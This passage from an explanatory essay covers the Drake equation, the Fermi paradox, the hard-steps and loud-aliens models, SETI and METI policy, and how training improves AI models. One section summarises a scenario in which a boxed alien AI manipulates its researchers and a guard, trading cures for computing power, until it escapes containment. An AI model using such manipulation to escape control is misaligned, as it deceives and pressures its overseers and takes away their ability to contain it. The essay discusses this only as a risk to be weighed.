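R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets in each of those systems. f_l is the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins, f_i is the fraction of those on which intelligence evolves, and f_c is the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the number of years a civilisation stays detectable.

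The terms before L multiply to give the number of new civilisations per year. Multiplying that by L gives the number alive at once, just as a town with 100 births a year and a life expectancy of 80 has about 8,000 people. Suppose ten stars form each year, all with planets, and one system in ten has a habitable planet. Suppose too that life always begins there, that it becomes intelligent one time in ten, and that one intelligent species in ten becomes detectable. A new civilisation then appears once a century. If each lasts 100,000 years, N is 1,000.

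Astronomers have measured the first two factors fairly well, but they know of only one planet with life. Published estimates of N therefore range from 0.0003 to 100 million.

### Why multiplying best guesses misleads

Most people who use the Drake equation put in a single best guess for each factor. Sandberg and colleagues use an invented example to show how badly this can mislead. In their example, the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star is the product of nine factors, each known only to lie between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each factor is 0.1, which gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is less than 1 in 10⁴³.

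But that calculation assumes every guess is exactly right. If a computer repeatedly draws each factor at random from its range, about 21 per cent of the simulated galaxies are empty. The average is still 100 civilisations, because a few draws with mostly high factors produce enormous numbers. The median is only about nine, and a few low factors can bring the number below one.

For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues first drew each factor from values that other researchers had published, which gave a 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy. They then used ranges based on their own reading of the science. Most of these span one to three powers of ten, but the range for the origin of life is far wider because nobody knows how life arose from chemistry. With these ranges, the average number of civilisations in the galaxy was 27 million, the median was 0.32, and the probability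 that we are alone was 52 per cent.

The fact that nobody has seen any aliens raises this probability, by an amount that depends on what one thinks the silence rules out:

| Evidence taken into account | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at 1,000 stars examined | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
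| No galaxy-wide civilisation in 100,000 other galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has ever settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Listening to nearby stars has hardly changed the odds. The 99.6 per cent figure depends on civilisations spreading through the galaxy and staying, which they may not do.

The range for the origin of life is the most questionable part of the calculation, since its standard deviation is 50 powers of ten. Sandberg and colleagues found a 41 per cent chance that we are alone even when they set every other factor to its most optimistic published value. A chemist who thinks that life starts readily on any wet, rocky planet would reject the range and so would not be persuaded. The calculation reflects current knowledge, so discovering life that began independently on Mars would immediately change the answer. Even so, the 30 per cent figure is based only on other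 researchers' guesses, most of them optimistic, and is already high enough that we should not be surprised if the galaxy is empty.

### How far away, and how long for an answer?

The number of civilisations determines how far apart they are. Treat the galaxy as a flat disc with a radius of 50,000 light years, a light year being the distance that light travels in a year, and suppose that N civilisations lie at random positions across it. A circle of radius r around us should contain N(r/50,000)² of them on average. The chance that it contains none is e raised to minus that number. Setting this chance to one half gives the median distance to the nearest neighbour:

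r = 50,000 × √(0.69/N)

With the 1,000 civilisations of the earlier example, r is about 1,300 light years. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so sending a question and receiving the answer would take about 2,600 years. The table also gives the travel time at a tenth of the speed of light, which is far faster than any existing spacecraft.

| Civilisations in the galaxy | Distance to the nearest (light years) | Question and answer | Journey at a tenth of light speed |
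|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 110 | 220 years | 1,100 years |
| 10,000 | 500 | 1,000 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 1,300 | 2,600 years | 13,000 years |
| 100 | 4,200 | 8,300 years | 42,000 years |
| 10 | 13,000 | 26,000 years | 130,000 years |

The distances in the top two rows come from a sphere instead of a circle, because the neighbours there are closer together than the thickness of the disc, which is about 1,000 light years. All the distances in the table are rough, because stars in the real galaxy are more crowded towards the centre.

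We could detect an alien signal at any time. A signal that left a planet 1,300 years ago might be passing Earth today, but we would detect it only if we were listening in the right way. If a new civilisation appears once a century and each one broadcasts in every direction, a new broadcast reaches Earth about once a century. A message could arrive just as suddenly, though people might need years to decipher it, if they could at all. A conversation would take much longer. If humans spoke first, a civilisation 1,300 light years away would hear from us after 1,300 years, and we would hear back after 2,600. If they set out to visit as soon as they heard us, travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, they would arrive 14,300 years after we sent our message.

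These delays mean that short-lived civilisations can never talk to each other. If one new civilisation arises each century and each lasts 1,000 years, only ten exist in the galaxy at once, and an answer would arrive some 25,000 years after the civilisation that asked the question had ended. Civilisations would have to last about 9,000 years for the typical one to get a single reply from its nearest neighbour.

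Humans have used radio for little more than a century, so our earliest signals have reached only about one part in two million of the galaxy's disc. *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Fermi Paradox* (2016) suggests that we have heard from nobody because this region is so small. This explains why nobody has replied to us, but not why we have heard nothing from civilisations that started millions of years earlier, whose signals would have crossed the galaxy long ago.

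### How much have astronomers searched?

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence, or SETI, looks mostly for radio and laser signals. To detect one, a telescope must be sensitive enough, point in the right direction, and tune to the right frequency while the signal is passing. In *Solar Hegemony*, the astronomer David Kipping (2025) repeats an estimate that what has been searched so far, compared with all the possibilities, is like a large bathtub of water compared with Earth's oceans.

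The famous SETI@home search was very narrow. From 1999 to 2020, volunteers lent the project their home computers to analyse recordings from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico. Arecibo could observe about a third of the sky, and usually covered any one point for less than a minute at a time. The recordings spanned a band 2.5 megahertz wide, less than a thousandth of the range between 1 and 10 gigahertz where SETI astronomers most want to look. The project's scientists reduced some 12 billion detections to about 100 candidates, and in 2025 they began checking these with FAST, a larger telescope in China.

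In December 2025 another project, Breakthrough Listen, pointed the Green Bank telescope in West Virginia at 3I/ATLAS, a comet from outside the solar system that a few people had suggested might be a spacecraft. The search found no artificial signal. In October, Kipping had summarized the whole field as having found "no compelling evidence".

Distance makes the silence even less informative. Sandberg and colleagues cite estimates that another civilisation with our technology could pick up our ordinary radio leakage from about 59 light years away. A powerful, deliberate transmission like the one Arecibo sent in 1974 might be detectable from between 100 and 4,800 light years away. If the nearest civilisation is 1,300 light years away, we would probably never notice its everyday broadcasts, and would hear from it only if it aimed a strong signal at us.

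Astronomers can look for much larger projects at much greater distances. A civilisation that used most of the starlight in its galaxy would have to give off that energy as heat, which would make the galaxy glow in infrared. One survey of 100,000 galaxies found none where anyone was using more than 85 per cent of the starlight.

### The hard-steps model

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter tried to infer how rare intelligence is from when it appeared on Earth. Humans evolved about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. Carter thought this was an odd coincidence, because evolution and the burning of a star are not directly connected. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should expect to be on a much younger Earth. If it usually took far longer than a star lasts, almost no planets would produce it, and the few that did would tend to do so late. Carter preferred the second explanation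 and concluded that our ancestors had passed one or two "hard steps", evolutionary transitions so improbable that each would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable.

The mathematics is simple. If a step takes an average of a years and a planet has only T years, with T much smaller than a, the chance of success is about T/a. For n such steps in sequence, the chance is

P ≈ Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

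where n! is 1 × 2 × … × n. Suppose there are three steps, each taking 50 billion years on average, and a planet that stays habitable for 5 billion. The chance that it completes all three is about 1 in 6,000. A planet that lasts twice as long has eight times the chance, because P rises with the cube of T. Cancer researchers had used the same model since 1953. A cell needs several rare mutations to become cancerous, and the rate at which cancers appear with age follows the predicted power law.

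On the rare planets that complete all the hard steps in time, the steps divide the available time about evenly on average, however much they differ in difficulty. The length of a typical gap therefore indicates how many steps there were. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) takes Earth's habitable period to be 5.4 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain. If that remainder is a typical gap, there were about four hard steps. If the typical gap is instead the roughly 0.4 billion years between Earth becoming habitable and life appearing, there were about twelve. These estimates are far apart, so the method gives only a rough count. The paper uses six as a middle value.

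### Were the steps really hard?

Biologists had largely left this argument to physicists and economists until *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) examined the usual candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals, and humans. Supporters of the model call these steps improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once.

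Mills and colleagues argue that an event can be unique without being improbable. The first species to make a breakthrough may leave no room for a second. It may also destroy the conditions it started from. Oxygen from photosynthesis, for instance, would now prevent life from starting again the way it once did. Or the breakthrough may have happened several times, with only one line surviving. Biologists long believed that complex cells had captured photosynthetic bacteria and turned them into permanent working parts only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they realised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing within the last 140 million years. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out long ago, nobody would know they had existed.

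If the steps were easy, something else must explain why humans took so long to appear. Mills and colleagues point to oxygen. People cannot live permanently with less than about 53 to 59 per cent of the present oxygen level, and an open fire needs about 88 per cent. Oxygen settled near its present level only around 400 million years ago, so humans could not have lived here for the first 91 per cent of Earth's history. On this view, humans appeared soon after the atmosphere could support them.

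They don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and nobody knows whether the rise of oxygen in their alternative, which living things produced, was bound to happen in time or was luck. But the coincidence that started the argument is also fairly weak evidence. If intelligence appeared at a random moment in Earth's habitable period, it would have a one-in-five chance of appearing in the last fifth, as ours did. Astronomers may eventually settle the matter by examining the atmospheres of other planets. If oxygen-rich air is common on old, Earth-like worlds, the steps up to photosynthesis cannot be very hard.

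### When would we meet loud aliens?

Hanson and colleagues used the hard-steps model to produce the best-known estimate of when we might meet aliens. They call aliens "loud" if they expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy, and "quiet" if they lack at least one of these traits. Loud aliens are much easier to study because we would probably see them if they were common.

The argument starts from the puzzle that humans seem to have appeared surprisingly early. About 95 per cent of stars will outlast the Sun, and some will last two thousand times as long. If intelligence requires six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long as Earth is 64 times as likely to produce it. Most civilisations should therefore appear on long-lived planets in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99 per cent would come after us, unless there were very few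 hard steps and no planet stayed habitable for very long.

Loud aliens would explain this by setting a deadline. Once they have filled the universe, no young civilisation can grow up in empty space, so anyone who finds themselves in empty space must have appeared early. The model has three parameters:

| Parameter | Data used to fix it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| How steeply the chance of a civilisation rises with time | Timing of events in Earth's history | Sixth power, plausibly third to twelfth |
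| How often loud civilisations start | Humanity's date, treated as typical | One for every 100,000 to 30 million galaxies |
| How fast they expand | No alien regions visible in the sky | More than half the speed of light |

The estimate of how fast loud aliens spread is based on the fact that we see none coming. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, if a civilisation starts a billion light years away and spreads at half the speed of light, its light reaches us after a billion years and its ships after two billion, so it is visible for a billion years before it arrives. If it spreads at 90 per cent of the speed of light, it is visible for only about 110 million years. Since we see no one coming, either there are no loud aliens or they spread very fast.

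With these values, loud aliens already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and our descendants would meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. For a sixth power and half the speed of light, the middle half of the simulated waits runs from 490 million to 2.2 billion years. For a twelfth power and three quarters of the speed of light, it runs from 190 million to 880 million years. Only one civilisation in a hundred meets another within 19 million years in the slower case, or within 6 million in the faster one. A civilisation may see others long before it meets them. In the faster case, three quarters of civilisations can see another within 425 million years of their own start, and many can from the beginning.

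These meeting times assume that our descendants also expand, at the same speed as the aliens, so the two frontiers meet partway. If humans stayed home, the wait would be more than twice as long.

If quiet civilisations sometimes become loud, the model also suggests that quiet aliens are rare. If one in ten did so, there would be only ten quiet civilisations for every loud one, and loud ones are millions of galaxies apart. With the middle estimate of six steps, there must be more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for every loud one before we should expect even one other to have existed in our galaxy. For us to expect one to be active here now, the ratio must exceed ten million, even if quiet civilisations last a million years. Ratios that high are possible if travel between galaxies is impractical, or if hardly anyone wants to try. Hanson and colleagues point out that this would be bad news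 for anyone who hopes our descendants will expand.

### Can one date tell us so much?

Whether our early arrival is a puzzle depends largely on the hard steps. *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2015) used a similar model without them and found that humanity was only slightly earlier than average, even if nobody ever expands. So if Mills and colleagues are right, there may be little earliness for loud aliens to explain. In Hanson and colleagues' model, fewer hard steps also mean a longer wait to meet aliens.

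There may be a simpler reason why we live so early. Kipping argues in *Solar Hegemony* that small, long-lived stars probably never produce observers, which would also explain why we orbit a fairly large star when three quarters of all stars are small red ones. He finds luck a worse explanation by a factor of about 1,600. His most cautious version rules out stars below about a third of the Sun's mass and assumes that planets can produce observers for only ten billion years. Hanson and colleagues had already objected to earlier explanations of this kind because life might take paths very different from Earth's, for instance on ocean-covered planets, where most of the known problems with small stars would matter less. But by their own figures, with six hard steps and a limit of ten billion years, humans would still be among roughly the earliest tenth of civilisations, which is unusual but hardly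 needs a cosmic deadline to explain it.

All of these arguments treat humanity as a typical case. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) quotes the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki, who object that no observations support the assumption "that we are typical in some class of observers". The paper replies that anyone can collect such evidence in a few minutes by checking whether their blood type, hair colour and country of birth are common. Most people will find that they are fairly ordinary humans, but this only weakly supports the claim that our civilisation is typical, since we can count other humans and have never seen another civilisation. Still, the assumption is hard to abandon entirely. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) explains that in a large enough universe, someone will see almost anything, so observations can test a theory only if we assume that ours are not extremely unusual. It also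 warns that the usual form of this assumption leads to paradoxes in which people seem able to change the probability of past events by making humanity last longer.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason from the fact that we exist, and the answer depends on which method we use. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, shows this with a simpler model that needs no hard steps. In the model, civilisations occasionally release machines that copy themselves and spread in all directions, leaving no room for new observers. If X is the number of waves of machines expected to have reached a given place by now, the filled fraction of the universe is 1 − e^(−X). For machines travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, half the universe would now be full if only one galaxy in a million had ever released them. Ten times as many releases would fill 99.9 per cent.

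Under one rule, we reason as if we were a random pick from the observers who actually exist. Finding ourselves in an empty region is then almost no evidence about X, because observers like us can live only in empty regions, however rare those are. Under another rule, we favour theories in which more observers exist, which implies a universe about 63 per cent full. Kipping gives no date for a meeting, but his model shows that if most of the universe is still empty, expanding machines must be either extremely rare or impossible, whether or not evolution had hard steps.

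Hanson and colleagues also assume that we would notice a region that aliens control. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues instead that machines could spread without making their galaxies look very different. The infrared surveys rule out only civilisations that use a large share of their galaxy's light. Hanson and colleagues accept that the changes might be subtle. In that case we can't infer from the empty sky how fast aliens expand, and astronomers might find faint circular borders on the sky where alien regions end. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) notes that a mostly full universe with an empty patch around us fits poorly with the usual assumption in cosmology that our region is typical, but that searches of distant galaxies could in principle test the idea.

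### Could it happen tomorrow?

The wait of hundreds of millions of years applies only to loud aliens, and none of these estimates rules out a quiet civilisation nearby. According to Mills and colleagues, most SETI researchers do not find the silence puzzling, because they have searched so little.

Aliens could even have settled much of the galaxy without our knowing it. *Galactic settlement of low-mass stars as a resolution to the Fermi paradox* (2022) suggests that a civilisation that wanted to last would move to smaller stars, which burn longer than the Sun, and would pass by stars like ours. Since no aliens have settled here, we know they haven't settled every Sun-like star, but we can't rule out that they have settled all the smaller ones. Old alien probes could also be lying undiscovered in the solar system. The physicist Paul Davies and Robert Wagner have proposed looking for alien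 objects in detailed spacecraft photographs of the Moon, but few people have searched for alien objects in the solar system.

A radio telescope could also pick up an artificial signal tomorrow. That would settle whether anyone else exists and make most of the probabilities above obsolete, but it would not shorten the delays. If the sender were 1,300 light years away, the answer to a question sent the same day would arrive in about the year 4600.

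## What would contact with aliens give us, and at what risk?

If superhuman alien minds already exist, nobody on Earth has to breed or build anything. But contact helps people only if they gain access to some of that intelligence. How much access they gain would depend greatly on whether contact is a bare signal, a message with usable content or a visit.

### A signal that shows only that someone exists

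The simplest discovery would be a beacon, a signal whose only content is that somebody sent it. The astronomer Michael Garrett (2026), in *Beyond the Beacon*, calls this "a fact rather than a practical resource". Astronomers would spend years studying the source and its surroundings, and people might think differently about their place in the universe. We would also have some evidence that civilisations can survive long enough to find one another. But the signal itself would not enable anyone to cure a disease or prove a theorem that they couldn't before.

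Astronomers might not know at first whether they had found a beacon. Garrett points out that a strong, steady signal could accompany a weaker one that carries information, and that only longer observation would reveal the weaker signal.

### A message that teaches

People would have to decode a message before they could learn from it. In an exercise called *A Sign in Space*, artists and scientists transmitted a simulated alien message and invited the public to decode it. The thousands of people who took part extracted the signal within days but took another year to work out that it contained a picture of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins.

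*Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (Heller, 2017) describes a similar test. Heller's pretend message was a string of 1,902,341 ones and zeros. That number is 7 × 359 × 757, a hint that the string should be cut into seven black-and-white pictures, each 359 dots by 757. Aliens might not use pictures, and Heller acknowledges that no such test can be truly blind, because sender and receiver are both human.

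AI would help with part of the work, because programs are already good at recognising patterns in unfamiliar radio signals. Garrett warns that interpreting the content is a different problem. A system trained on human languages could produce a fluent translation that reflects its training more than the message. Scientific claims would be the easiest to check. If a translation gave the mass of an undiscovered particle and physicists then found a particle with that mass, they could trust the translation much more.

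Even a perfect translation of an alien library would make people better informed without making them more intelligent. Students today know a lot of physics that Newton did not, but few have his ability. The library could still be worth more than all of human science, and it might include methods for improving brains or building artificial minds. People would have to carry out those methods themselves, which would involve delays and dangers.

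A message could deliver superhuman intelligence directly only if it contained a mind in the form of software. Garrett credits this idea to the writer Brian McConnell, who anticipated something like an alien language model that would be valuable and unpredictable. Sending such a program need not take long if the data rate is high. An AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 trillion bits. Sending it would take about six months at a million bits per second, but about 50,000 years at ten bits per second, the rate of the message that the Arecibo telescope sent in 1974.

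### A visit

Visitors could bring superhuman minds to Earth without us having to decode or build anything. They might be machines. The historian of science Steven Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, suggests that intelligent probes could roam the galaxy and study young civilisations as anthropologists study human cultures. A probe in the solar system could answer a question within hours, instead of the centuries it would take to get a reply from a distant star.

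Alien visitors would decide what to tell us, and we could not force them to tell us more. A ship of 1,000 tonnes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light has as much kinetic energy as 100,000 megatons of TNT, many times the yield of all the world's nuclear weapons. Anyone able to make the journey at that speed would be able to destroy us, whatever their intentions. We would have more control over a beacon or a message, since we could at least decide not to run a program or follow an instruction it contained.

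### Would the aliens be much older than us?

The hope of learning from aliens rests partly on the idea that they would be ahead of us. Suppose that 99 civilisations in every 100 last 1,000 years and the other lasts a million. The 99 last 99,000 years in total, so a civilisation that exists at a random moment is about ten times as likely to be the long-lived one as one of the others.

Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020), in *Contact Inequality*, put this into a mathematical model. If τ is the average lifetime of all civilisations and the chance of detecting one is proportional to its lifetime L, the lifetimes of those we detect follow

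p(L) = L e^(−L/τ) / τ²

The average of this distribution is 2τ, twice the average for all civilisations. We know only that our own civilisation has lasted this long, so the model also allows for uncertainty about τ. The first civilisation we detect will probably be older than ours as long as τ could plausibly exceed about 2.7 times our present age, or about 350 years if we count our age from the invention of radio.

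The exponential curve behind the model is a guess, but it roughly fits how long families of animals survive in the fossil record. The conclusion would reverse if civilisations became much harder to detect as they aged. Kipping and colleagues think this unlikely, because hiding would take deliberate effort and a lot of resources. They also accept that age does not guarantee better technology. Still, a civilisation that has had radio for 100,000 years has had a thousand times as long as we have had to improve its members' intelligence.

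### Would they be machines?

Dick argues that most intelligence in the universe is probably artificial. His argument has three premises: intelligence could have appeared billions of years ago, technological civilisations can last far longer than a century, and deliberate improvement works much faster than biological evolution. He adds what he calls the Intelligence Principle, that a society able to increase its intelligence will do so, because societies that don't will fall behind. Biological brains can improve only so far, so he expects societies to turn to machines within about 1,000 years of building their first computers. If civilisations then last a billion years, only about one in a million would still be biological at any given time.

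The astronomer Seth Shostak makes a similar argument about timing in *What ET Will Look Like and Why We Should Care* (2009). He argues that a species that invents radio soon develops artificial intelligence, so astronomers who search only planets suitable for life may be "chasing a very short-lived prey". The philosopher Susan Schneider agrees that the greatest intelligences may be machines descended from biological civilisations, and writes in Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything to Be an Alien* that alien and artificial intelligence "may not be so distinct".

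Dick's figure of one in a million depends heavily on how long civilisations survive. If they typically last 10,000 years and machines take over after 1,000, one in ten would be biological. If the machines usually fail soon after replacing their makers, biological civilisations could be the majority. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) simulated the Drake equation with separate survival times for the two kinds of intelligence. In a scenario where artificial minds last a long time, the chance of detectable artificial intelligence in our galaxy was 3.5 per cent, against 1.5 per cent for biological intelligence. That is a ratio of only a little over two to one, and the most likely result was that neither kind would be found.

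The Intelligence Principle also generalises from one species, which has not finished the transition it is supposed to illustrate. Dick admits that nobody has a reliable theory of how cultures evolve, and that moral objections might slow the change more than enthusiasts expect. Smithsonian Magazine also mentions an old but weak objection, that machines can become only as clever as their designers. Chess programs have long beaten the people who wrote them.

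If Dick and Shostak are right, waiting for aliens is another way of meeting artificial minds, but ones that somebody else designed. Their makers, or earlier machines, would have chosen their goals without considering humans, and we could not inspect or correct the process. Futurism's *The Goals of Extraterrestrial AI May "Conflict With Those of Biological Life"* reports Schneider's concern that those goals might clash with ours. She notes that people cannot even guarantee control of a superintelligent machine built on Earth.

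Machine aliens might also have little interest in teaching us. Dick thinks they would want to learn about young civilisations but would be unlikely to send us radio messages. The physicist Frank Wilczek, whose views Centauri Dreams summarises, suggests that advanced machines would stay small because distant parts cannot exchange signals quickly. Light travels just over an inch in the time a computer running at ten billion steps a second takes to complete one step. Compact machines in cold, empty space would be very hard to find. A reader of the site objected that individuals within a civilisation want different things, so a few could still send out probes or messages even if nearly all the others preferred isolation.

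### Can anyone make a message safe to read?

The astronomer Michael Hippke and the physicist John Learned argue in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018) that a complex message from aliens could be dangerous even if its senders never leave home. Destroying humanity with a message would take fewer resources than sending a fleet of warships, and we can't know the senders' intentions. Hippke and Learned also argue that nobody could certify such a message as safe.

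People could protect their computers from a simple picture or text by printing it and studying it on paper, though the content might still cause panic. A long message full of diagrams and algorithms would need a computer. If the senders had compressed it, readers would have to run billions of steps of an alien program just to unpack it. Inspecting the program beforehand would not guarantee that it was safe, because no general method can determine what every possible program will do.

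The obvious precaution is to run the program on an isolated machine. Hippke and Learned imagine an extreme version, a computer on the Moon with fusion bombs ready to destroy it. In their scenario, the message contains an AI that offers to share a galactic library. Running the AI would be pointless unless researchers talked to it. It might offer a cure for cancer in return for slightly more computing power, then propose another trade. It might tell a guard that it can save his dying daughter. If news of the cure leaked, millions of people might demand the AI's release. Hippke and Learned conclude that if there is any chance of escape in each period, the AI will eventually get out.

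The arithmetic behind that conclusion is correct only if the yearly chance of escape does not shrink towards zero and the experiment never ends. If the chance is 1 per cent each year, the total risk is 63 per cent over a century but just under 10 per cent over ten years. Researchers could therefore greatly reduce the risk by setting a date to destroy the machine and keeping to it. They could also refuse to build anything they did not understand, but would then lose some of the benefits.

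An ordinary computer virus is less plausible, because the senders would have to attack computers they had never seen and that might not have existed when they sent the message. The danger is greater if the message includes instructions for building a suitable computer, because anyone who followed them would solve that problem for the attacker.

Hippke and Learned think the risk of reading a message is very small and the possible benefit very large, and they "strongly encourage" people to read it. Requiring certainty that a message is safe would also rule out all software from strangers. Garrett prefers careful handling to refusal and is more worried about human mistakes, such as acting on a wrong translation or running instructions that nobody understands.

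No single group could decide for everyone whether to handle a message cautiously or refuse it. If the signal repeated, anyone with a good enough telescope could record it. Garrett points out that large technology companies have the computers, the AI and in some cases the antennas to work on a message privately, and that they would have no duty to publish what they found. Governments would have similar motives for secrecy. A group that paused to check for danger might expect a rival to run the program first.

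### Should anyone transmit to the stars?

Some people want to send messages instead of waiting for them, which is called METI (messaging extraterrestrial intelligence). In 1974, Frank Drake and his colleagues used the Arecibo telescope to send what was then the most powerful broadcast aimed into deep space. They pointed it at a star cluster about 25,000 light years away, so no answer could arrive for about 50,000 years. Later senders have chosen much closer stars.

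*Sending and Searching for Interstellar Messages* (2007) defends transmission by arguing that searching is pointless if every civilisation listens and none sends. It calls opponents' anxiety "superstitious fear". But a civilisation can consistently hope that others will transmit while thinking it unwise to do so itself, especially if it is young and weak and so has more to fear than an older one.

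Opponents of sending messages to aliens object mainly that a few people would be taking a risk on behalf of everyone. Nobody knows how large the risk is, but even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means an average of 8,000 deaths. No ethics committee would let researchers impose that on people who had not agreed, and many of those affected could not agree because they would be born long after the message was sent. The senders could reply that contact might bring enormous benefits, which silence could deny to future people. Those benefits might make transmission a good gamble, but they would not give an observatory or a private group the right to take it. *The Last Arecibo Message*, a 2024 proposal for a successor to Drake's broadcast, accepts that senders must address the risk before they transmit.

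Defenders also argue that aliens can already detect us. Our radio leakage has been falling, but Kipping and colleagues list many other signs that a distant observer might find, including polluted air, the heat of cities and rings of satellites. This weakens the case for silence towards nearby civilisations with excellent telescopes, but much less so for distant ones, because the light that carries signs of industry has travelled only a few hundred light years. Oxygen has been visible in our atmosphere for far longer, but it indicates life, not technology. A powerful beam could also alert astronomers who would otherwise have overlooked us.

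Even if aliens know we are here, a message might change what they do. Supporters of METI must believe this, or they would have no reason to transmit. They therefore can't argue that transmitting is harmless just because aliens can already detect us. Some astronomers have instead proposed hiding Earth, using lasers to mask the dimming it causes when it passes in front of the Sun, which distant observers could use to find us.

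### What scientists have agreed to do

The main rules for handling a discovery come from the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles* (2026), which replaced a version from 2010. Scientists adopted the original in 1989. Under the new rules:

- Discoverers should check the evidence with other organisations, preferably using different instruments.
- If it holds up, they should promptly tell the public, other scientists and the Secretary-General of the United Nations.
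- They should publish the data, including any content they have detected, and store copies in at least two places.
- Nobody should reply until the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies have held consultations.

The rules are voluntary. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) explains that the drafters decided against asking institutions to sign them. In 2024 they tried wording on replies that was stronger than the 2010 version's, and in August 2025 softer wording. In September they settled on a clear statement that no reply should go out before the consultations. Nobody has yet worked out how those consultations would run.

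In its press release, the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) calls a reply a decision for all of humanity and says more than 350 researchers were involved in the update. The drafters invited roughly that many people to comment in August 2025 and received 30 responses to the main questionnaire. The declaration may be sensible, but it does not give its drafters a mandate to speak for the world.

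A footnote also excludes messages sent before any detection. Under the rules, scientists should therefore not reply to aliens who have contacted us, but they may send messages to aliens whose existence and character are unknown. Boyle (2026), in *SETI Panel Revises Recommendations for Dealing With 'Disclosure Day'*, quotes Douglas Vakoch, the president of METI International, who says that the United Nations has so far refused to make the subject a priority. Vakoch expects a discovery to change that, and thinks experts should keep trying to make contact in the meantime. He may be right about the United Nations, but its inaction does not give experts permission to send messages.

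### The cost of waiting

Listening for alien signals harms nobody. It requires no one to give up having children, creates no new mind and does not reveal our location. It is also cheap. When Breakthrough Listen began in 2015, its backers pledged 100 million dollars over ten years, an amount easily justified by even a small chance of an enormous discovery.

Relying on aliens for greater intelligence would do far more harm, because the problems it might solve would remain while we waited. About 60 million people die every year. If a superhuman mind could prevent one in a hundred of those deaths, each year without it would mean 600,000 preventable deaths. The people who die during the wait have not agreed to it, just as bystanders have not agreed to the risks of transmission.

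Nothing we do would reliably shorten the wait. Better telescopes make us more likely to notice a signal, but only if one is already reaching us. If we sent a message, we could get a reply within 20 years only if someone were listening within ten light years, and we have no reason to expect a civilisation that close. *The Fermi Paradox revisited* (2022) calculates that civilisations must last more than about 3,000 years before two-way communication becomes likely. Waiting for a conversation therefore means relying on humanity to survive that long without alien help.

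Many philosophers think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. On that view, a society that only listened for alien signals would do less wrong than one that ran a coercive breeding programme or released a dangerous machine, even if more people died as a result. But those deaths would still matter, and a society can listen while also looking for cures and for safe ways to increase intelligence. Someone with an incurable disease could reasonably object to a government that gave up those efforts in the hope of a signal that might never come.

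## Why can machine intelligence be improved faster, and how far has it come?

Engineers can measure a machine's mistakes, adjust it and measure again within seconds, and they can copy every improvement exactly. The other routes are slower because breeding means waiting for children to grow up, and alien contact means waiting for signals to cross the galaxy.

### How training improves a model

An AI model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude is an enormous formula that turns an input, like the start of a sentence, into an output, like a guess at the next word. The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters, which start with random values. Some models have a trillion of them.

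Developers train the model on huge amounts of text. For each word, a computer notes the probability p that the model gave to the word that actually comes next. The error is

L = −ln p

A model that gives the correct word a 20 per cent chance has an error of 1.61, and one that gives it 21 per cent has an error of 1.56. Calculus shows how much the error would change if any one parameter rose slightly, and a computer can work this out for all the parameters together. It then moves each one a little in the direction that reduces the error:

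new value = old value − η × slope

The slope is the change in error per unit of change in that parameter, and η is a small number that keeps the steps short. The computer then repeats the procedure with more text, perhaps a million times for a large model. Models learn grammar and algebra because both help to predict text, without anyone writing them into the formula by hand.

Developers then use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a person grades each attempt, and the computer adjusts the parameters to make successful approaches more likely. A program can grade millions of attempts at a coding or mathematics problem, since it only has to run the code or check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes recent gains in those two fields to this method. The method is harder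 to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

Breeding provides much less information per cycle than training does. A test gives one score for a whole person, some 16 years after birth, and breeders can't tell from it which of that person's thousands of relevant variants helped. They can only decide whether the person has children, who each inherit a random half of the person's genes, good and bad together. Polygenic scores help breeders estimate which variants matter, but a laboratory selecting embryos still has to choose among random combinations. Training corrects every parameter separately, so it would be more efficient than breeding even if their cycles took the same time.

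### The two cycles compared

| | Selective breeding | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a cycle | About 28 years | Seconds for a training step, months for a new model |
| Variants tested | One for each child born | Many small trial models at once, and millions of attempts at tasks |
| Copying | Impossible; a child gets half of each parent's genes | Exact, in minutes or hours |
| Learned skills | Each person spends years learning them | Every copy has them from the start |
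| Extra hardware | The body limits the brain's size and energy | Owners can add chips |
| Speed of signals | Up to about 120 metres a second in nerves | About 200 million metres a second in optical cable |

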